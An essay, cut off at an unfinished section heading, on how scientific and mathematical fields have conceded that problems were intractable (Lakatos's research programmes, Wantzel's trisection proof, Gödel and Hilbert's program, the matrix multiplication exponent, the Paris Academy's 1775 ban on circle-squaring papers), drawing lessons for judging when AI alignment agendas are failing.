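# How research programs have conceded that a problem was intractable, and what AI alignment could learn from them

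## What it means for a field to give up on a problem

Researchers sometimes stop working on an unsolved problem because a proof rules out the solution or the money ends, and sometimes they drift to other work without announcing it. A field, funder or group makes a *concession* when it accepts, explicitly or through its conduct, that it should give up a problem or an approach to solving it. Some concessions prevent decades of wasted effort, while others turn out to be mistakes.

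AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Alignment researchers work in *agendas*, which other fields call research programs. An agenda is a sustained line of work with a shared goal, methods and assumptions. Developers keep building more capable systems whether or not any agenda succeeds, so it matters how early people can tell that one is failing.

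### Four claims that sound alike

"It can't be done" has at least four meanings, and each needs different evidence.

Giving up on a problem can mean concluding that no solution exists. For example, the Greeks had a proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly two, so no future technique will find one. Only an impossibility proof can support a claim this strong, and it applies only to solutions of a stated kind under stated assumptions. If numbers other than fractions are allowed, the square root of two is a solution.

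Giving up on a problem can mean concluding that a particular method cannot solve it. In the 1820s the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. These equations still have solutions, and numerical methods can compute them to any desired precision. Hilbert's program, an attempt to prove mathematics consistent by restricted means, failed in a related way. Outside mathematics, such claims usually rest on repeated failure rather than proof.

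Giving up on a problem can mean deciding that a solution costs too much. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator already under construction in Texas. Its estimated cost had risen beyond what Congress would pay, though nobody had shown that the machine would not work.

Giving up on a problem can also mean concluding that a solution will not come in time. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour weather forecast that had taken weeks to calculate by hand. The forecast was badly wrong, but even an accurate one would have been useless that late. Electronic computers removed that obstacle about thirty years later. In alignment the deadline comes from outside the field, because a method for controlling very capable systems is worth much less if developers have already deployed them.

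A problem is *intractable* if it can't be solved with the methods, money or time available. This is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible, but people confuse the two. When a problem is repeatedly called too expensive, people come to believe it is impossible, and they go on believing it after the price has fallen. Supporters of a struggling line of work, on the other hand, argue that it should continue because nobody has proved it impossible, which doesn't answer the objection that it will finish too late.

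### Lakatos's account, and Feyerabend's objection

Most fields will never get an impossibility proof. They have to judge whether a problem is intractable from a run of disappointing results, and researchers can nearly always blame a disappointing result on something other than the central idea. Imre Lakatos built his account of science around this difficulty in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He argued that we should appraise a whole research program rather than a single theory.

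A program has a *hard core*, the central claims that its members agree not to give up. Around the core is a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which connect it to observation. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are a hard core. To predict tonight's sky from them, an astronomer also needs assumptions about the planets' positions and masses. A failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and members of the program respond by keeping the core and changing the belt. If a planet strays from its expected orbit, they look for an unseen body pulling on it.

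Keeping a theory's core despite contrary evidence is sometimes the right thing to do, though it can look like cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts two of his examples. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but astronomers had accepted the moving Earth long before then. Astronomers also knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory. They kept that theory too, but Einstein's work eventually showed that its core was wrong.

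Lakatos called a research program *progressive* as long as its theory predicts new facts with some success, and *degenerating* when it only explains facts after chance or a rival program has uncovered them. His favourite example of a degenerating program was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and explained why it had come in Russia only after it happened.

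Programs that do not make empirical predictions can degenerate too, which matters for alignment because some of its agendas are largely mathematical. Lakatos's example was the program of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence partly confirms scientific theories. Each sub-problem led to further sub-problems, and Carnap solved many of them. By the end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program was producing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. It looked busy to its members throughout, but the problems it was solving had lost their connection to the one it had started with.

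None of this determines when to stop. Lakatos admitted that no single anomaly, nor even a proof of inconsistency, immediately defeats a program, and that a program far behind its rival may still recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend thought this admission fatal to Lakatos's standards. He argued that they have practical force only with a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But anyone who sets a limit can be asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standards, and with one, they are open to much the same objection that Lakatos had raised against philosophers who would reject a theory at its first failure.

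In reply, Lakatos separated appraising a program from telling its members what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it. He wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. The scientist's one duty is to keep a public record of the program's successes and failures and not deny it. But he added that journal editors should refuse a degenerating program's papers and research foundations should refuse it money.

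The addition moves the decision from researchers to funders and publishers. Feyerabend's problem remains, because a foundation needs to know when to stop as much as a scientist does, and a program without money or journals will struggle to recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as still open and gives an awkward example. In 1974 Lakatos's colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the program of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that later generations far outscored their parents and grandparents, which heredity could not explain. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's conclusion in 1974 would have stopped funding the program that later did better.

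Still, Feyerabend's objection works against a time limit offered as a universal standard of rationality, but has much less force against one that particular people agree on for their own purposes. A funder who grants five years does not have to show that five is more rational than six. Such a *stopping rule*, a condition for ending the work that the parties set before anyone knows the results, will sometimes end a program that deserved another year. But it also sets a date on which somebody has to read the public score.

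### Why insiders seldom concede

A research program's own members are best placed to judge whether it is failing, but they also have the most to lose from concluding that it is, because their skills, posts and students are tied to the approach. The published record makes the program look more successful than it is, since failed studies are published less often than successful ones. Members can also always cite a theory, such as Copernicus's, that looked unpromising before it succeeded.

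Psychologists have proposed a further reason, *escalation of commitment*: people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Barry Staw studied how personal responsibility and the results of a decision affect later commitment to it in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974). In the version published in a journal in 1976, 240 business students played an executive dividing up a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, learned how that division had fared, and then split another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. Students whose own choice had failed gave the division chosen earlier about $13 million on average. Those whose own choice had succeeded, and those who followed another executive's choice, whether it had succeeded or failed, gave it between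 $8 million and $10 million.

The result has not held up well. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists two attempts to repeat the study. One, from 2021, had 365 participants and found no escalation, and people put more money into the more promising projects. The other, from 2022, had mixed results. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, studied a functioning organisation and found conditional support for one remedy, which is to give the later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first. That remedy is easy to adopt and makes sense even if the psychology is uncertain, because someone who did not start a project has less reputation at stake in it.

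There is much better data on what happens to a field when a leading insider dies suddenly. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and Feyerabend listed the death of an influential figure among the unreasoned ways majority opinion shifts. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's idea in biomedical research.

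The researchers started with 12,935 elite life scientists and identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, software collected the articles closest to it in content, regardless of who cited or worked with whom. The researchers treated each collection as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. They built 31,142 comparison subfields in the same way around papers by 5,809 elite scientists who had not died, matching on the paper's journal, year, number of authors and citations, and on the scientist's age. They then compared the change in output after a death with the change over the same period in the matched subfields.

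Total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, enough to offset the entire fall within five years. Non-collaborators' output of papers in the most-cited 1% grew by about 38%, while their output in the least-cited quarter did not grow. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

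Hardly any of the stars had formal power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to deter outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4%, not clearly different from zero, after the death of one below the median. Surviving collaborators seem to have mattered too. Among the more-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, and showed no clear rise where more had. Azoulay and colleagues note that these last comparisons are correlations.

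In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They left that judgement out of the 2019 abstract, which seems right. The subfields were not failing, and the newcomers mostly worked on their central questions, drawing on newer and different literature, without overturning existing work. The study suggests that new approaches come largely from people who had been staying away, and that a field can lack challengers for reasons unrelated to the strength of its ideas. It is not evidence that insiders defend failed ideas. How far this applies to alignment is unclear. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and alignment is small, young and concentrated in a few organisations.

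### Two errors, and who pays for them

A field can persist too long or give up too early. It makes a *mistaken concession* when it gives up on a problem or method that later proves workable.

When a field persists too long on an intractable problem, its funders waste money and its students spend their training on a method with no future. Rival approaches get less money and fewer recruits. The senior people who could stop the work lose the least, because they keep their posts for as long as it continues.

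When a field gives up on a problem too early, the researchers on the abandoned line of work lose their jobs immediately. The people who would have used the solution lose more, but they usually never find out. Anyone can add up what was spent on a program that ran too long, but a mistaken concession comes to light only if somebody kept working on the problem or came back to it later. Any list of known mistaken concessions is therefore probably too short.

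In alignment, both errors mostly harm the public. If the people behind a method won't admit that it doesn't work and a developer relies on it, users and bystanders bear the harm. If researchers drop a method that would have worked, the same people face very capable systems without it. The severity of an error also depends on what other research is under way. Dropping one agenda out of ten frees its people to work on the other nine, while dropping the only agenda aimed at a particular danger leaves nobody working on that danger. Keeping a sole agenda going also has a drawback, because without a rival its members have little to measure their progress against.

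## Concession by proof: angle trisection and Hilbert's program

An impossibility proof is the firmest reason a field can have for giving up on a problem. But for a century mathematicians ignored the proof that a compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle, and they argued for years over how much of Hilbert's program Gödel's incompleteness theorems had refuted.

### Why nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle

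Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The ruler is used only to draw a straight line through two points, and the compass to draw a circle around one point through another. These tools allow infinitely many constructions, so nobody can rule them out one at a time. The proof that no such method exists identifies a property that every constructible length has, and shows that the method would require a length without it.

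A compass-and-straightedge construction starts with two points one unit apart on a coordinate grid. Every further point lies where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Finding where a circle crosses a line or another circle may also take a square root, because the equation is quadratic. So every constructible length can be calculated from whole numbers using only arithmetic and repeated square roots.

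This restricts the length's *degree*, which is the highest power of x in the simplest polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients that the length solves. A fraction has degree 1, and √2 has degree 2 because the simplest such equation it solves is x² − 2 = 0. Once √2 is available, arithmetic gives only numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, so it takes two fractions to specify each number. Each new square root doubles the number of fractions needed, to four, then eight, and so on. By a theorem of algebra, the degree of any number in the collection divides that count, so the degree of a constructible length is always a power of 2.

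Now take an angle of 60 degrees, which is the corner of an equilateral triangle and easy to draw. Anyone who could trisect it would have an angle of 20 degrees, and could mark off a length equal to cos 20°. For every angle θ, cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. If θ is 20°, the left side is cos 60°, which is 1/2. Writing x for cos 20° and doubling both sides gives

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

The degree of cos 20° is 3 unless cos 20° also solves an equation of lower degree with rational coefficients. If it did, the cubic would split into factors with rational coefficients, one of them of degree 1, so some fraction would solve the cubic. Substituting y = 2x turns the cubic into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0, and a fraction can solve an equation of this form only if it is a whole number that divides 1. The only candidates are 1 and −1, for which the left side equals −3 and 1, so no fraction solves it. The degree is therefore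 3, which is not a power of 2, so no construction exists.

The proof rules out only a general method for trisecting angles exactly with a compass and unmarked straightedge. Some angles are still easy to trisect with these tools. A third of a right angle, for example, is 30 degrees, which is half the 60-degree angle of an equilateral triangle. Adding two marks to the straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle. And since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, repeated halving with the original tools can approximate a third of any angle as closely as needed.

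### A proof that almost nobody read

Pierre Wantzel, an engineering student in Paris, published the first proof that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle in 1837. He also proved in the same paper that they cannot double the volume of a cube, which requires the cube root of two, another number of degree 3. Wantzel wrote a construction as a chain of quadratic equations, each using the roots of the earlier ones, and combined the chain into a single equation whose degree is a power of 2. He then had to show that if the chain is as short as possible, no equation of lower degree has the same root. His argument for this step had a gap, which the Danish mathematician Julius Petersen closed in the 1870s.

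Lützen (2009), in *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, searched the nineteenth-century literature on these problems and found only one reference to Wantzel's proof, in Petersen's doctoral thesis, which was written in Danish. General works did not start crediting Wantzel until the 1930s. Yet his paper had appeared in one of the two leading mathematical journals of its day. Most mathematicians had believed the result since late antiquity, so it was not controversial. The proof had a gap, but apparently nobody noticed it until Robin Hartshorne did around 2000, so it did not put readers off.

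Wantzel was not well known, and he died at 33. Some readers probably also thought the matter was already settled. René Descartes had given a loose argument in 1637, and an influential history of mathematics from 1758 treated the impossibility as proved. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss claimed that ruler and compass cannot produce certain regular polygons, including the nine-sided one, which implies that these tools cannot trisect a 120-degree angle. He left out the proof, allegedly for lack of space.

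But Lützen thinks the main reason was that few mathematicians of the 1830s regarded such a theorem as important. They thought that solving a construction problem meant producing a construction, and they saw a proof that none exists as a comment on mathematics, useful mainly for sparing people wasted effort. Gauss gave that reason for mentioning his own result. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel had proposed asking first whether a solution exists, so that "no" would count as an answer, but this view became common only late in the century. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. It follows that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle with straightedge and compass, and mathematicians immediately hailed the proof as the end of that problem.

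In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert told an international congress that old problems of this kind had found "fully satisfactory and rigorous solutions, although in another sense than that originally intended". *The history of mathematical impossibility* (Lützen, 2019) explains that counting impossibility proofs as solutions let Hilbert claim that every mathematical problem has a solution. His slogan was that mathematics contains no *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know".

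Mathematicians had stopped expecting a construction long before Wantzel's proof, so the proof did not cause the concession. The Paris Academy had refused since 1775 to examine any more attempts at squaring the circle. Impossibility proofs earned more recognition in the years between Wantzel's and Lindemann's, and by 1882 a mathematician could become famous for closing a line of work. Researchers in a field that gives no credit for this have less reason to produce such results, and may overlook the ones that appear.

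### Hilbert's program

Hilbert was also confident about the foundations of mathematics, which were in trouble. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logical system, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected to treating infinite collections as finished wholes, and was willing to give up much of classical mathematics. Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl joined Brouwer. In 1921 Hilbert responded with a plan to preserve all of classical mathematics.

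The plan's first step was to formalise mathematics by writing down its axioms and rules of inference so exactly that a proof becomes a string of symbols, which anyone could check without knowing what the symbols mean. The second was to prove that no valid proof in this system ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. An inconsistent system is worthless because, in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

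A consistency proof that used the disputed reasoning would not have persuaded anyone who doubted that reasoning. Hilbert therefore restricted the proof to methods he called *finitary*, meaning reasoning about concrete signs that a person can survey completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives some of his examples. Anyone can see that joining the strokes 11 to 111 gives the same row as joining 111 to 11. The claim that a prime lies between p + 1 and p! + 1, for a particular p, is finitary because a finite search settles it, whereas the claim that a number with some property exists is not finitary if there is no limit on where to look. Consistency is a suitable target because it amounts to the claim that any given string is not a proof of 0 = 1.

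By the later 1920s Hilbert was comparing mathematics to theoretical physics. Nobody can check a statement about infinite sets by calculation, just as nobody can see an electron. But a finitary consistency proof would guarantee the truth of any result that followed from such statements and could be checked by calculation.

Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* explains the technique Hilbert's group relied on. It starts with a supposed proof of 0 = 1 containing a term that stands for "a number with property A", and replaces that term with 0 throughout. If this makes a line of the proof false, some other number in it must have property A while 0 does not, so that number is used instead. The result is a derivation of 0 = 1 from true statements about particular numbers, which is impossible. The method works with one such term, but when terms are nested, each replacement can invalidate the others,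 so a proof that the process ends is also needed.

Hilbert's group repeatedly thought it had found a consistency proof. Wilhelm Ackermann's 1924 dissertation contained an incorrect one for a version of analysis, the theory of the real numbers. John von Neumann's corrected version left out mathematical induction. Ackermann then devised another procedure, and in 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that the consistency of number theory was established and that only an elementary theorem was missing for analysis. Von Neumann worked on the program but did not trust such announcements. Formica, in *Von Neumann's Methodology of Science*, quotes a 1931 letter in which von Neumann complained that Hilbert claimed to have proved things when this was "not even approximately the case".

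### Gödel's two theorems

The logician Kurt Gödel found his incompleteness theorems while trying to prove that analysis is consistent, as Hilbert wanted. They concern any formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check.

Gödel began by coding formulas as numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. Then the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Each prime marks a position, and its exponent gives the code of the symbol there. Since every number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it corresponds to a calculation with code numbers. T, although a theory of numbers, therefore contains a formula Pr(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y.

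Next Gödel built a sentence that refers to itself. A formula with a blank for a number, such as "_ is even", has a code number, and one can write that number into the formula's own blank. Let A be this formula: "If you take formula number _ and write its own number into its blank, the result has no proof in T." Let a be A's code number. Writing a into the blank of A gives a sentence, G. G states that if you take formula number a and write its own number into its blank, the result has no proof in T. Formula number a is A, so that result is G. G is therefore true exactly if T contains no proof of G.

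If T contained a proof of G, that proof would have a code number, and a calculation with that number would prove in T that G has a proof. That statement is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore contains no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true. T contains no proof of G's negation either, provided that T proves no false statements about numbers. This is the first incompleteness theorem. Adding G as an axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the same construction then produces a new sentence of the same kind for the larger system.

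The second theorem builds on that argument, which showed that if T is consistent, then G is true. The reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T. Let Con(T) be the formula expressing that no number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1. Then T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

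Hilbert wanted to justify strong methods by weak ones. He had never wanted a system to prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent system can prove that along with everything else. But if finitary reasoning is a small part of mathematics, a system T that formalises all of mathematics includes it. Anyone with a finitary proof that T is consistent could then rewrite it inside T, and the second theorem rules that out.

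### Who conceded, and when

Von Neumann was the first to give up on Hilbert's program. He had presented Hilbert's position on the opening day of a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, and was in the audience when Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem on the last day. On 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had derived the second theorem, which Gödel had already found. On 29 November he wrote that Gödel's result "has solved negatively the foundational question". He was lecturing on Hilbert's proof theory in Berlin that winter, and a student remembered him announcing one day that nobody could achieve Hilbert's objectives. Jacques Herbrand, a French logician then in Berlin who had worked on the program, wrote to a friend in December that Gödel's work had "destroyed some quite solidly anchored ideas". Sieg's *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* quotes both the student's recollection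 and Herbrand's letter.

Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, understood the theorem as soon as he studied the paper in January 1931, but he drew a weaker conclusion from it. He wrote to Gödel that a finitary consistency proof was impossible if every finitary argument could be formalised in the system, and that he did not consider this settled. Gödel agreed, and had left the question open in his own paper. By 1933 Gödel had informally changed his mind. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?*, he credited his final conviction largely to Alan Turing, who gave a precise definition of a formal system later in the decade. Until then, the theorems might not have applied to some unfamiliar kind of system.

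Von Neumann did not publish his own verdict. In a note that Sieg quotes, he explained that he had decided not to mention Gödel because Bernays and Gödel still saw some hope for proof theory. He thought they were wrong but did not want to argue the point there. His Königsberg lecture, published in 1931, still treated the consistency of classical mathematics as an open question that "only the future" would settle. Anyone relying on the published record would have thought that the program's best young member still had hopes for it.

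Hilbert never conceded. In 1931 he published two papers that dealt with the problems Gödel had raised but did not mention him. Gödel complained to a friend, asking how Hilbert could write such a thing "after what I have done". In the foreword to his 1934 textbook with Bernays, Hilbert called it a mistake to think that Gödel had shown the program to be hopeless. He thought the theorems showed only that consistency proofs for stronger systems would need a sharper use of the finitary standpoint.

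Hilbert could say this because he had never defined "finitary". He had given examples, and his group had sometimes gone beyond the simplest of them. Of the definitions philosophers have since proposed, Charles Parsons's allows less than *primitive recursive arithmetic*, a weak system for step-by-step calculation, and William Tait's allows exactly that. Georg Kreisel's goes as far as *Peano arithmetic*, the standard formal system for the whole numbers. On all three accounts, finitary reasoning stays inside Peano arithmetic and therefore cannot prove it consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that the methods Hilbert's group counted as finitary before Gödel also fit inside Peano arithmetic. So Hilbert's foreword is defensible only as a proposal to extend the finitary standpoint. Finitary methods were chosen because nobody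 doubted them, and any new method would need a separate justification.

Michael Detlefsen offered another defense of the program in 1986. The second theorem concerns one particular formula, Con(T), and he argued that other formulas could express consistency equally well. One could, for instance, count a derivation as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code number has the opposite conclusion. Since 0 ≠ 1 has a short derivation, derivations of 0 = 1 with larger code numbers would not count, and T could prove itself "consistent" in this sense. But a system could be consistent in this sense even if someone could derive 0 = 1 in it. Hilbert would probably have rejected such readings, which do not rule out the contradictions that worried him.

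### Gentzen's proof and the smaller programs

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, a younger member of Hilbert's school, published a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He had to assume something that can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, but he limited that assumption to a single principle.

The principle concerns *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and the rest comes ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω + ω, and much later by ω², ω^ω and taller towers of ω's. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen assigned each derivation in Peano arithmetic an ordinal below ε₀ and gave a procedure for simplifying it. Applied to a derivation of a contradiction, the procedure would always produce another one with a smaller ordinal, so the ordinals would decrease forever. Gentzen ruled this out by assuming *transfinite induction up to ε₀*, the principle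 that every descent starting below ε₀ ends after finitely many steps. A descent from ω, for example, must first go to some finite number, and only finitely many steps can follow.

Gentzen called the principle indisputable. It is less extravagant than it sounds, because the proof uses finite notations for ordinals, which anyone can compare by calculation. But a person who seriously doubted ordinary induction would hardly accept an extension of it. The proof still depends on an assumption beyond the finitary methods, though it identifies exactly what that assumption is.

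Much of Hilbert's program survived in this relative form. Logicians still measure the strength of a formal system by the smallest ordinal that suffices to prove it consistent. In the early 1930s Gödel, and independently Gentzen and Bernays, showed that classical arithmetic is consistent if Brouwer's stricter version is, so for whole numbers the classical methods carry no extra risk of contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson later showed that finitary methods can justify a substantial part of ordinary analysis, though not all of it. Formica shows that von Neumann instead kept Hilbert's axiomatic method but gave up on guaranteeing it. By 1947 he was arguing that classical mathematics produced elegant and useful results and stood on at least as sound a foundation as the existence of the electron.

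Hilbert also wanted to solve the *decision problem*, which was to find a mechanical procedure that determines, for any statement of elementary logic, whether it is logically valid. This aim failed too, with less dispute over what had failed. Members of his group had found procedures for special cases. To show that no general procedure exists, somebody first had to define "mechanical procedure", and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing did so independently. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The modern version of his argument starts from the assumption that one machine could tell whether any given machine will eventually stop. An engineer could then build a second machine that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the first machine cannot exist. Since a logical formula can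 describe a machine's whole run, a general decision procedure for logic would supply the impossible machine. The two definitions turned out to cover the same procedures, and logicians accepted the negative answer, though the procedures for special cases still work. Writers on AI have since used similar arguments to claim that nobody can verify what an advanced system will do.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

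In November 2026 a proof ended an expectation that computer scientists had held for decades. Multiplying two matrices, which are n-by-n tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in the 1960s to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and discovered that seven are enough. Splitting large matrices into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers.

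Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2, and an online catalogue of open problems still listed this as the running conjecture in its entry *Matrix Multiplication* in August 2026. Progress towards it had nearly stopped. The record stood at about 2.3713, and the computer scientist François Le Gall, in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), called the improvements since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". Researchers had a credible explanation for the slow progress, having proved that even broad generalisations of their main method could never get below about 2.3078. The proof left open whether a different method could.

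The explanation was half right. In early October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, using a different method, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how mathematicians then found their own proofs and extended the result to every number system in which division works. By the end of the month the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written up the proof in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Three of the mathematicians also showed that this new kind of argument could not give an exponent below 9/4, which, judging by the problem's history, looked like one more barrier on the way to 2.

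On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm of any kind can beat an exponent of 9/4. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, that algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Enough rounds would shrink these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm can exist. The value of the exponent has a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

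Ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes 10¹⁸ multiplications to multiply two matrices with a million rows each. An exponent of 2 would have meant 10¹², and the true exponent gives about 3 × 10¹³. The theorem concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed for arbitrary matrices as they grow without limit. It does not apply to matrices with special structure or to the speed of programs in everyday use. Problems whose best known algorithms rely on matrix multiplication may have faster solutions that avoid it.

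The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote the next day that "we now, finally, know the right answer". Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident the answer was 2, and he had doubted it without a strong argument. He was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, because he had thought that nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. So experts had misjudged both the answer and the difficulty of proving it.

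### Why a proof can leave room for dispute

Von Neumann could concede within three months because he could check Gödel's argument himself. He even found its most damaging consequence, the second incompleteness theorem, on his own. Gödel's youth and Hilbert's fame had no bearing on whether the steps were valid. Von Neumann also lost little by conceding. He left the credit for the second theorem to Gödel, but the formal methods he had learned in Hilbert's school were as useful as before.

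The more exactly a problem is stated, the more a proof forces others to agree. The exponent ω has a precise definition, so a proof that it equals 9/4 would leave nothing to argue about except whether the proof is correct. The decision problem became equally definite once Church and Turing defined a mechanical procedure. Hilbert promised a proof by finitary methods, but only he could have said for certain which methods those were. Bernays and Gödel were reasonable to wait in 1931, because nobody had yet shown that all finitary arguments fit inside a formal system.

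If Hilbert had published a list of permitted methods in 1921, Gödel's theorem would very probably have ended the original program ten years later. The list might also have discouraged Gentzen, whose proof came from asking how far one could extend the finitary standpoint. Lakatos would have let Hilbert continue as long as he kept an honest public record of the program's successes and failures. In 1934, that record would have said that the original promise had failed and a weaker one had replaced it, but Hilbert told his readers that reports of the failure were wrong.

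## Concession by refusal to review: circle squaring, perpetual motion and cold fusion

Institutions that take claims from the public often have to decide which ones to read before anyone has proved that what they claim is impossible. Even when there is a proof, some claimants can't follow it or don't accept it. Several institutions have therefore refused to read certain claims, or have asked for far more evidence than usual. Only the institution concedes, and the claimants usually keep trying.

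### The Paris Academy stops reading

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving and examining papers on squaring the circle. La Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, had submitted the paper that prompted the vote. The Academy had harshly criticised his earlier attempt in 1772. He now argued that π is exactly 256/81, about 3.16, using his own definition of a quantity's square root as one eighth of that quantity. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than 300 papers on the subject that the Academy had received since 1686.

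The Academy had no proof that the problem was impossible, and Lindemann's came 107 years later. Johann Heinrich Lambert had published a proof in 1768 that π is not a fraction, but it attracted little notice and did not settle the matter, since √2 isn't a fraction either and is easy to construct. The members were nevertheless confident that the problem was impossible. As early as 1701, the Academy's memoirs included the remark that geometers would long since have declared it impossible if they were willing to go by strong likelihood without a proof.

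One of the four reasons the Academy published for its decision was mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued in the seventeenth century that the "indefinite" quadrature of the circle is impossible. *17th century arguments for the impossibility of the indefinite and the definite circle quadrature* (Lützen, 2014) explains that the indefinite problem is to find the area of any slice of a circle from its radius and chord, whereas the "definite" problem concerns only the whole circle. Newton's argument was roughly that as a radius sweeps round and round the circle, the chord keeps returning to the same length while the area swept keeps growing, so each chord length corresponds to infinitely many areas. For a given chord, a polynomial equation in the area has only finitely many solutions, so no such equation can relate the two. But a rule that fails for slices in general might still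 work for one special case, just as a right angle can be trisected although most angles can't. The Academy simply assumed that the whole circle was no exception.

The other reasons were practical. More than seventy years' experience had convinced the Academy that criticism never dissuaded anyone. A public declaration would help to dispel a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. The Academy also believed it had a humanitarian duty to act, because the obsession had ruined several families.

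Jacob checked the last two reasons against the archives. About one author in ten asked for a reward, and the rumour can be traced to a false report about a will. In 1714 a magistrate, Rouillé de Meslay, had left the Academy money for two prizes, one for better ways of finding longitude at sea. His son contested the will, and in 1717 a literary journal wrongly reported that it also provided money for squaring the circle. The talk of ruined families was exaggerated. Only ten or so of the roughly 150 authors Jacob identified defended their work unreasonably. One was the Lyon doctor Jacques Mathulon, who deposited a large sum with a notary for anyone who could prove him wrong. According to Jacob's *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières*, the academician François Nicole did so in 1727, and a court had to award the money, which went to the poor.

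### The members who wanted to teach

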